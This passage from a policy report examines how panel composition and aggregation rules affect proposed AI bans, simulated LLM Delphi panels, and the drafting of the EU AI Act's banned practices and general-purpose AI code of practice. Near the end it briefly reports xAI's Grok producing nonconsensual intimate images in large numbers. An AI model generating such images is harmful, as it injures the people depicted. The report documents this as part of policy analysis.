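How organisers combine the answers is part of the procedure too. In the invented panel of engineers and employees from the start, engineers rate help with bioweapons 4.6 and emotion recognition 2.8, employees rate them 3.9 and 4.5, and a harm needs a 4 for a ban. Assume for simplicity that everyone gives exactly their group's average. These are the bans under four different rules:

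| A harm is banned if | 10% engineers | 20% engineers | 60% engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The panel's mean is at least 4 | Emotion recognition | Both | Bioweapons help |
| The panel's median is at least 4 | Emotion recognition | Emotion recognition | Bioweapons help |
| Either group's mean is at least 4 | Both | Both | Both |
| Both groups' means are at least 4 | Neither | Neither | Neither |

Under the median rule, the larger group decides the result, so the result changes only when engineers become the majority. The mean also reflects how strongly people feel. When engineers make up 20% of the panel, their high rating for bioweapons help is enough to raise the panel's mean above the threshold.

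The last two rules don't depend on the shares, so inviting more engineers can't change the result. If one group bears nearly all of a harm, as employees do with emotion recognition, it seems unfair to let everyone else outvote them, and letting either group obtain a ban protects them. If bans are costly and hard to reverse, requiring both groups to agree protects people who would lose something useful.

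But somebody still has to decide which groups count. If the organisers leave out the employees, the "either" and "both" rules each ban bioweapons help and allow emotion recognition. Adding a third group can only add bans under the "either" rule (which becomes "any") and can only remove them under the "both" rule (which becomes "all").

Splitting a group has similar effects. Suppose a third of the employees work in hospitals and rate bioweapons help 4.5, while the rest rate it 3.6. Together they average 3.9, so employees would not obtain a ban on their own. If the hospital staff were counted separately, they would obtain one under the "any" rule. So an organiser who can't change group sizes can still influence the bans by deciding who counts as a group.

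### Reweighting a lopsided panel

When a panel has the wrong proportions, pollsters' standard correction is to weight each person by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the panel. Suppose a panel has 80 engineers and 20 other employees, and should represent a workforce that is 10% engineers. Each engineer gets a weight of 0.10/0.80 = 0.125, and each of the other employees gets 0.90/0.20 = 4.5.

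Without weights, the mean for emotion recognition is 0.8 × 2.8 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 3.14, and with them it is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.33. The mean for bioweapons help falls from 4.46 to 3.97. Reweighting therefore replaces the ban on bioweapons help with a ban on emotion recognition, even though no one has changed an answer or joined the panel.

The correction makes the result depend mostly on 20 people, which reduces its precision. Statisticians estimate the effective size of a weighted sample as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here that is 100²/406.25, or about 25, so the weighted panel of 100 is about as precise as a properly balanced panel of 25.

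The method breaks down with very small groups. Only two of the 272 experts in the Delphi study of AI risks said they were from Africa. If these two were a random sample and their answers had a standard deviation of 1 on the five-point severity scale, the usual 95% interval for the African average would extend about nine points either way, more than twice the distance between the top and bottom of the scale.

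Replacing one person would also change the result far too much. If a new African expert answered 5 where the old one had answered 2, the average for Africa would rise by 1.5. The worldwide average would then rise by nearly 0.3 with population weights, compared with 0.011 without them. In the hypothetical panel, 0.3 is more than enough to create or remove a ban.

Weighting also assumes that the people who answered resemble those who didn't, a problem that more precision wouldn't solve. The two African experts had to work on AI, hear about the survey and agree to spend time on it. A Kenyan content moderator or a Nigerian farmer might see AI quite differently. Weighting can't add a view that nobody on the panel holds, so the only remedy is to recruit more people.

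### Giving each panel a different job

Some designs give each group a separate task instead of averaging engineers' views with employees'. In 1993 the German sociologist Ortwin Renn and colleagues proposed a three-step procedure with a different panel for each step. First, organised groups with a stake in the decision name the values at issue. Experts then estimate how each option would affect those values. Finally, citizens chosen by lot weigh the results and recommend an option. Renn's team had already used versions of the procedure for energy policy in West Germany and sewage sludge disposal in New Jersey.

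For software that screens benefit claims, claimants' groups might list wrongful accusations and the right to a hearing as concerns, while a taxpayers' association might list money lost to fraud. Experts would have to estimate the effects on all of these, including the ones they found hard to measure. The citizens would then have to consider those estimates when choosing. This limits the damage any one unbalanced panel can do, although the experts may never consider a value that no invited group mentions.

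*Understanding Risk*, a 1996 report by the US National Research Council, objected to keeping facts and values in separate stages. It describes analysis and deliberation as complementary ways of understanding a risk, and recommends using both in every task, starting with defining the problem. The dispute over rat livers and dioxin shows why that might help. If residents and the paper industry had discussed beforehand how to treat borderline tumours, the pathologists would have known before they started counting how bad each kind of mistake was. But interested parties would also have had a chance to influence the count, which Renn's separate steps make harder.

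In the late 1990s, Andy Stirling and Sue Mayer interviewed 12 people from different sides of the British debate on genetically modified crops about ways of growing oilseed rape. The options included organic farming, conventional farming and several ways of controlling a modified variety. In their method, which they called multicriteria mapping, each person chose their own criteria, gave them weights, and scored every option under optimistic and pessimistic assumptions. Multiplying each score by its criterion's weight and adding the results gave each person a range for every option. Stirling and Mayer reported the 12 sets of ranges side by side, without trying to produce a single result.

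An invented example shows what an average would have hidden. Two people score two policies on emotion recognition at work from 0 to 100:

| | Ban it | License it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 30 to 50 | 55 to 70 |
| Employee | 70 to 90 | 40 to 75 |
| Average of the midpoints | 60 | 60 |

The panel members disagree, though their average is a tie that could be mistaken for indifference. The engineer prefers licences under every assumption. The employee prefers a ban unless bans turn out nearly as badly as possible and licences nearly as well as possible. A legislator could, for example, ask the employee what kind of inspection would make licences work that well.

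Mapping can't show how many people hold each view, and 12 interviews would be a poor basis for estimating that. It also leaves the decision to someone else. But a legislator who sees the disagreement at least knows there is still a choice to make. The Carnegie Mellon team came to a similar conclusion about its own rankings. In *2000 Progress Report*, Morgan, Dekay and Fischbeck (2000) argued that decision makers need a "thick description" of where participants agreed and disagreed, as well as the ranking itself.

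### Panels without people

A newer way to hold the procedure fixed is to replace the people with language models. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave models the roles of five experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. They then put these simulated experts through Delphi studies and compared the results with those of real panels.

In one comparison, two panels of cybersecurity experts estimated how likely an attacker was to develop working malware with help from AI systems at five levels of ability. Their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. A simulated panel that used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 differed from the first human panel by 5.0 points, and one that used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 differed from it by 12.8.

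This result is less impressive for the models than it may seem. If GPT-5.1 was 5.0 points from the first panel, and the two human panels were 16.6 points apart, the model must have been at least 11.6 points from the second. It would have looked much worse if it had been compared with the second panel alone.

The gap between the human panels is more important for anyone studying panel composition. Both panels were specialists in the same field, and they still differed by 16.6 points. If an industry panel and a civil society panel differed by 10 points on a question like this, their backgrounds might have nothing to do with it. Researchers would need several panels of each kind to find out, and most of the comparisons between medical panels had only one of each.

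Simulated panels can also isolate an effect of the procedure. One question was about how much a ransomware attack costs its victim. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay lose $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the average over all successful attacks, but the question was about victims who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz made this explicit in the wording, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. The original error could easily have been mistaken for a difference of opinion. A human Delphi study typically takes three or four months, so it would make sense to look for ambiguous questions with a simulated panel first.

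The models are far less useful for studying the effect of different people. In the first round of a related study, two invented experts running on the same model differed by 2.4 points on average, while the same invented expert running on two models differed by 4.8. After the experts had read a summary of one another's answers, the gaps were 0.5 and 4.4. Five experts with different job titles on one model therefore answered almost like one panelist, and their answers depended more on which company's model was used than on their profession.

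It is also unclear whose views such a panel would reproduce. Lorenz and Fritz asked for probabilities, not for what people should refuse to tolerate, so their results don't answer this. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers to American opinion polls with those of 60 demographic groups. Models that developers had tuned with human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people, and telling a model to answer as a member of another group helped only modestly. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But an organiser who replaced benefit claimants with simulated ones would still have to ask some real claimants the same questions to show that the answers matched.

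## Who turns a ranking into law: the European Union's banned AI practices

A panel can recommend a ban, but only a legislature can make it law. In the European Union, the process took six years, from the appointment of an expert group in 2018 to Article 5 of the AI Act in 2024. The proposals went through open consultations, the European Commission, the national governments and the European Parliament. Most of these stages produced a draft, so anyone can check when each ban appeared, who was asking for it at the time, and how its scope changed.

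### Half the seats for industry

In June 2018 the Commission appointed 52 people to its High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked them for ethics guidelines, followed by policy recommendations. *No red lines* (Klöver and Fanta) counts 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google and IBM and three from industry associations, together half the group. Ten organisations worked on consumer protection and civil rights, and only four members were experts in ethics. Some members later left and were replaced. The final 50 were 23 people from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public bodies, according to Commissioner Breton's (2022) answer to a question in Parliament.

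Breton defended the number of companies, saying that the group had to cover research, business and law as well as ethics, and that the Commission wanted companies of different sizes from different sectors. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, who was a member, thought industry had too many seats and pointed out that no academic expert on data protection had one. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reports that the Commission refused to release the members' declarations of independence because they contained personal data. It also reports that Access Now, a digital rights group with a seat, receives money from technology companies, so members' interests can't be judged by their sector alone.

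### From red lines to critical concerns

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining red lines. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide that they are AI. A leaked early draft listed applications that "should not happen on EU-territory", according to Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*.

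AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines*, published for consultation in December 2018, called them "critical concerns" instead. The members said they hadn't agreed on how concerning these areas were. The draft mentioned that autonomous weapons might reduce collateral damage, and it asked for transparency and, ideally, an opt-out when authorities score people in a limited area such as schooling. The earlier label was gone, but a different section still said that "citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government".

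The final guidelines of April 2019 contained neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". Metzinger blamed the industry members. In *AI at the service of society*, his slides for a European Parliament event that March, he had already called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" (Metzinger, 2019). Pachl gave Klöver and Fanta a similar account, saying that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the industry association Digitaleurope, had made sure the term disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Haggstrom (2019), who had helped Metzinger a little with the drafting, shared his disappointment but also agreed with him that the guidelines were the best document of their kind in the world.

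Others involved were less critical. Smuha, who had coordinated the group for the Commission, replied in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the group worked by consensus, so no set of stakeholders could impose its views. Every member signed the guidelines, although each had the right to publish a dissent. Hasselbalch, a member of the group, wrote in *A human centric approach to AI* that the story of industry against civil society was very simplistic because both camps had competing interests of their own.

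The consensus rule is a weaker defence than it seems, because it gave every member a near-veto, as at the Beijing meeting. One determined company could have blocked a red line just as easily whether the group included two companies or 23, so the rule may have mattered more than industry's share of the seats. The standard procedure allowed a vote if consensus failed, but industry held half the seats and, if united, could have denied the red lines a majority.

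Some of the pressure to cut the draft came from outside industry. The December draft had a fifth concern, about AI that might become conscious, make its own moral judgements or improve itself without supervision. According to Klöver and Fanta, two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if the passage stayed, and it shrank to a footnote. Smuha reports that members argued about it until the last hour of their last meeting, and that they often didn't divide by stakeholder group on the most controversial points. The draft's more than 500 commenters were divided over the passage in much the same way as the members.

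### The same group, eleven weeks later

On 26 June 2019 the group published its second report, addressed to European institutions and governments. It recommended a ban on the mass scoring of individuals with AI and told governments to refrain from disproportionate and mass surveillance, according to *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* by ALLAI, which members of the group had founded. Access Now's *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* criticised the report for trying to spread AI as quickly as possible, but applauded its call for a scoring ban and for specific criteria for red lines.

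Essentially the same people who declined to call anything non-negotiable in April asked for a ban in June. The main difference was the task, which was to write voluntary guidelines for developers in April and recommendations for legislators in June. Hasselbalch had argued in April that scoring and autonomous weapons needed regulation rather than ethics guidelines, and other members may have thought the same. The change in task seems to explain the different result, although the public criticism in April could also have changed some minds. A ban on scoring citizens probably also affected the companies in the group very little.

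### What 1,215 respondents wanted

In January 2020 the Commission was considering banning facial recognition in public places for up to five years. Statewatch's *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition* reported that the Commission had dropped the idea by the time it published its White Paper on AI on 19 February. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, two ethicists from the expert group complained that the Commission had mostly ignored the group's detailed proposals.

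The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) page shows that the public consultation ran from 19 February to 14 June. It therefore began on the day the facial recognition ban was already missing, so the respondents can't have been responsible for removing it. The Commission later gave these figures in the explanatory memorandum to its proposed law:

| Type of respondent | Contributions | Share |
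|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 406 | 33.4% |
| Companies and business associations | 352 | 29.0% |
| Civil society, including trade unions | 160 | 13.2% |
| Academic and research institutions | 152 | 12.5% |
| Public authorities | 73 | 6.0% |
| Others | 72 | 5.9% |

Individuals' share of respondents to the White Paper consultation was almost six times their share in the later consultation on guidelines, but not all of them answered independently. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, offered its supporters proposed answers in *Public consultation on the "White Paper on Artificial Intelligence"* (2020).

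The question about remotely identifying people in public places, for instance by their faces, did include a ban among its options. According to the Commission's summary, 28% of respondents wanted a general ban, 29% wanted specific EU rules before anyone used such systems, and 15% would allow them in certain cases under conditions. Another 4.5% wanted stricter conditions than those in the White Paper, 6% thought no new rules were needed, and 17% had no opinion.

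These answers could support quite different laws, because the 29% who wanted legislation first could be counted on either side. Campaigners could include them in the 57% who opposed using the technology under the rules of the time. The Commission could include them in the 49% who would accept it once there were new rules, if a law that allowed some uses would satisfy them.

Elsewhere in the questionnaire, respondents who wanted bans sometimes had to write them in. In its *AI Consultation Response* (2020), EDRi chose "Other" on one question and used the 500 characters available to ask for bans wherever the danger to fundamental rights was too great. The uses that worried it most included predictive policing, emotion analysis, autonomous weapons and decisions about essential public services. Access Now's *Submission to the Consultation on the "White Paper on Artificial Intelligence"* (2020)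 called for a ban on biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance. By September the Commission was again saying that "nothing is excluded", according to Biometric Update's *European Commission hasn't completely ruled out biometric facial recognition ban*.

### From four bans to eight

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 with four bans. Two covered manipulation, one through techniques people aren't conscious of and the other by exploiting weaknesses due to age or disability. The third covered social scoring by public authorities. The fourth barred police from identifying people in public places in real time, except to search for missing children and other victims, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to look for suspects in 32 categories of crime that carried a maximum sentence of at least three years.

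Campaigners found the list too short and its terms too narrow. ALLAI's *AIA in-depth #2* concluded that the bans on manipulation covered only "a very rare and narrow set of practices". In August 2021, EDRi's *Submission to European Commission adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* asked for a ban on remote identification in public places by anyone, for any purpose. Access Now's *Submission to the European Commission's adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) proposed more bans and a way to update the list. More than 100 civil society groups issued joint demands in November 2021.

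They had influential allies. In June 2021 the EU's data protection authorities called for bans on recognising people's faces, gait or voices in public places and on most emotion recognition. In October the Parliament voted 377 to 248 for a non-binding resolution against police facial recognition in public, predictive policing and private databases of faces.

National governments deliberated more privately. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a working paper for restricted distribution, collected written comments from 17 governments in November 2021. The Council's joint position followed in December 2022. It widened the bans to cover social scoring by private companies and to protect people who are vulnerable because of their social or economic situation. It also weakened the ban on real-time identification by giving police more room to use it.

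In June 2023 the Parliament adopted its own version by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. It banned real-time identification in public without exceptions and added four practices that weren't on the Commission's list. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council settled the final list that December after three days of talks.

| Practice | Expert group, 2018–19 | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
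|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | No separate red line | Ban on subliminal techniques | Adds purposeful manipulation and deception | Ban, if it causes or is likely to cause significant harm |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | No separate red line | Ban, for age and disability | Adds social or economic situation | Ban, including social or economic situation |
| Social scoring | Early red line; group recommends a ban in June 2019 | Ban for public authorities | Ban for everyone | Ban for everyone, under conditions |
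| Predicting individual crime | No red line | Allowed as high-risk | Broad ban, including predictions about places | Ban only if based solely on profiling or personality |
| Building face databases by indiscriminate scraping | No red line | No ban | Ban | Ban |
| Emotion recognition | Raised with identification | Disclosure; police use high-risk | Ban in policing, borders, work and education | Ban in work and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
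| Sorting people by sensitive traits from biometric data | No red line | Disclosure | Ban | Ban, with an exception for some police data |
| Real-time identification in public | Early red line | Ban for police, with three exceptions | Ban for everyone | Ban for police, with three exceptions |
| AI that conceals it is a machine | Early red line | Disclosure | Disclosure | Disclosure |
| Autonomous weapons | Early red line | Outside the Act | Outside the Act | Outside the Act |

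The first eight rows are the prohibitions in the Commission's outline of Article 5, from the questionnaire that ECNL answered. Legislators added the ban on AI-made intimate images in 2026. Access Now had asked for a way to update the list, but the Act provides only for the Commission's yearly review.

### Who uses the technology

The last two columns show that nearly everything the Parliament wanted survived where companies, employers or schools would use the technology, but the final law weakened every one of its demands on police use. The bans on scraping faces, on private social scoring and on reading emotions at work all became law. Emotion recognition by police and border guards stayed legal. The ban on predicting crime no longer covers neighbourhoods, and it covers predictions about individuals only when they are based solely on profiling or personality traits. The Parliament had also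 wanted to ban most identification from recorded footage, but the final law permits it with authorisation.

Governments run police forces and sit in the Council, so they were negotiating over their own powers. In January 2025 the journalists' collective Investigate Europe, which had obtained records of the ambassadors' meetings, reported that France had led the push for exceptions. The Act also excludes national security.

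The Parliament did win some safeguards. The final text cut the 32 categories of crime to 16 and required that the crimes carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, up from three. Police normally need prior permission from a court or an independent authority, and a country must pass a law before its police can use real-time identification. A government can therefore still choose the complete ban the Parliament wanted.

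### Six systemic risks become four

Article 5 deals with uses of AI. For the most capable general-purpose models, the AI Act instead requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A code of practice sets out how they can do this. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the law.

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, invited companies, academics, civil society groups and others to take part in the drafting. Almost 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. They split into four working groups, chaired by 13 independent experts who wrote the text. Participants could comment, but the chairs decided what to do with the comments, so who the chairs were probably mattered much more than who the participants were.

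Access wasn't equal either. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which track lobbying, complained in April 2025 that companies developing the models had their own workshops with the chairs, while other participants had to submit questions online and vote on which ones the chairs would answer. The Commission had a practical reason to meet the companies separately, because they would have to carry out the assessments. But the meetings also gave the companies more chances to influence what they would have to assess.

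The list of risks changed as follows:

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm | Main list | Main list | Must assess |
| Cyberattacks | Main list | Main list | Must assess |
| Loss of control | Main list | Main list | Must assess |
| Harmful manipulation | Main list | Main list | Must assess |
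| Automated AI research | Main list | Counts as a capability that may create other risks | Same as third draft |
| Large-scale discrimination | Main list | Optional | Must consider when looking for further risks |

The second draft had kept discrimination on the main list, but only illegal discrimination. When the third draft made it optional, the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, objected that companies could now ignore risks to fundamental rights. Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow the law through a code. The final version partly addressed these objections. A company that signs the code must now look for risks to fundamental rights, democracy and public health, among other things, but only the four named risks need a full assessment whatever the company finds.

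Companies complained more about the code's other demands than about its list of risks. Meta refused to sign and said the code went far beyond the AI Act. Google signed but warned that the code could slow down AI in Europe, citing copyright and trade secrets. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter lists intimate images made without consent as a possible further risk, not as one of the four that every signatory must assess. Within months, xAI's Grok was producing such images in huge numbers.

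Discrimination may have been demoted because of lobbying, or because of how the AI Act defines systemic risk. Under the Act, a systemic risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and simple programs can discriminate too. However, the Act's introductory text includes harmful bias and discrimination among its examples of systemic risk, so the chairs were free to keep it. Companies' ability to measure the risks may have mattered more. Several developers already tested their models for help with weapons and cyberattacks under their own safety policies, but there was no agreed test for discrimination by a model with uses as different as tutoring and screening job applicants.

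The four risks resemble the Beijing scientists' red lines much more than Article 5. One of those scientists, Yoshua Bengio, chaired a working group on the code, but that doesn't show that the panel shaped the list of risks. His group dealt with technical ways of reducing risks, while a different group, under Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna, dealt with identifying them. The code doesn't forbid any of the four outright. Each company defines the level of risk it considers acceptable, explains why, and agrees not to proceed if a model exceeds it.

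### One sentence from 193 governments

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, had 24 experts draft its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2020. Governments then negotiated the text, and all 193 member states adopted it in November 2021. Randolph and Rotenberg trace the Recommendation's position on bans partly to Michelle Bachelet, then the UN's human rights chief, who had called for a ban on AI that does not comply with human rights law.

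The Recommendation says that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". It makes no exception for police. This would be surprising if the people who negotiated a text determined how strict its limits were, because the Recommendation needed the support of China and Russia, among others, while the EU's version went through an elected parliament with many critics of surveillance.

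This is less surprising because the sentence commits governments to little. A recommendation isn't binding, and this one doesn't define mass surveillance, so a government with extensive camera surveillance can agree to the sentence and maintain that its own surveillance is targeted. The AI Act, by contrast, allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for breaking a ban. Its drafters had to define "real-time", "remote" and "publicly accessible", and the governments could negotiate over each definition.

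The Council circulated the 17 EU governments' comments on the AI Act on 18 November 2021, and five days later the same governments were among the states that adopted the UNESCO text. They accepted an unqualified sentence on surveillance in the non-binding UNESCO text but insisted on exceptions in the AI Act, which would be binding. The delegates may have come from different ministries. Even so, a text's legal force seems to have affected its limits on surveillance more than the kind of government negotiating it did.

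### Four explanations for a ban

If consultation determined the EU's list, bans should appear after the people consulted ask for them and cover roughly what they asked for. At least three other things could explain the list. Existing law may already forbid a practice or put it beyond the EU's powers. The institutions may have traded concessions. Or legislators may have chosen bans that an inspector could enforce.

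The documents suggest that bargaining shaped the rule on real-time facial recognition. Civil society groups, data protection authorities and the Parliament all asked for a complete ban, and 28% of respondents to the White Paper consultation had wanted one. The final rule was close to the Commission's original proposal, with more safeguards, and fell between the positions of the Parliament and the governments. In a survey about four police uses of the technology, Germans wanted much the same regulation for live and later identification, so public opinion did not produce the distinction between them. The ban applies only to the police because EU data protection law already prevents most private companies from identifying passers-by by their faces.

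Existing law best explains the ban on scraping faces, which the Commission had not proposed. In 2022 the Italian, Greek and French data protection authorities each fined Clearview AI €20 million for collecting faces from the internet without a legal basis. The Parliament voted for the ban the following year, and the governments accepted it without an exception for the police. They gave up little by banning something that regulators already considered illegal. Campaigners also deserve some credit, because the Parliament had been criticising such databases since 2021.

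This explanation needs care because it can account for opposite results. Overlap with other laws made the scraping ban easy to accept, but it was also the Commission's reason for not proposing a ban on AI for malware in 2026. Existing law is a more convincing explanation when it leaves legislators no choice. Autonomous weapons were among Metzinger's red lines, and the Parliament had opposed them since 2018, but defence is mainly a matter for national governments, and the AI Act doesn't apply to military uses. Choosing different members for the expert group would not have changed that.

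Social scoring is the best evidence that consultation can affect which AI practices are banned. The expert group discussed it in 2018 and recommended a ban in 2019, the Commission proposed one in 2021, and both the Council and the Parliament extended it to companies. But almost everyone consulted opposed the practice, including 193 governments. A group with fewer companies or more ethicists would probably have made the same recommendation, so the case doesn't show that it matters who is consulted. Social scoring was also easy to oppose, because no EU country ran a general scoring system for its citizens.

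Enforcement explains the form of some rules better than their presence on the list. Metzinger's red line against AI that hides its identity became a duty to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, and an inspector can check whether a chatbot does so. The ban on manipulation is harder to enforce because an authority has to establish that a technique distorted someone's behaviour and that significant harm followed or was reasonably likely. Those conditions also suited companies that feared a ban on ordinary advertising, so it is unclear from the wording whether legislators had inspectors or advertisers in mind.

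The Beijing scientists' red lines came too late for Article 5, so none of these explanations is needed to account for their absence. The scientists finished their meeting on 11 March 2024, three months after the negotiators had settled the list and two days before the Parliament's final vote. The expert group had put self-improving AI in a draft in 2018, but two academics threatened to leave if it stayed.
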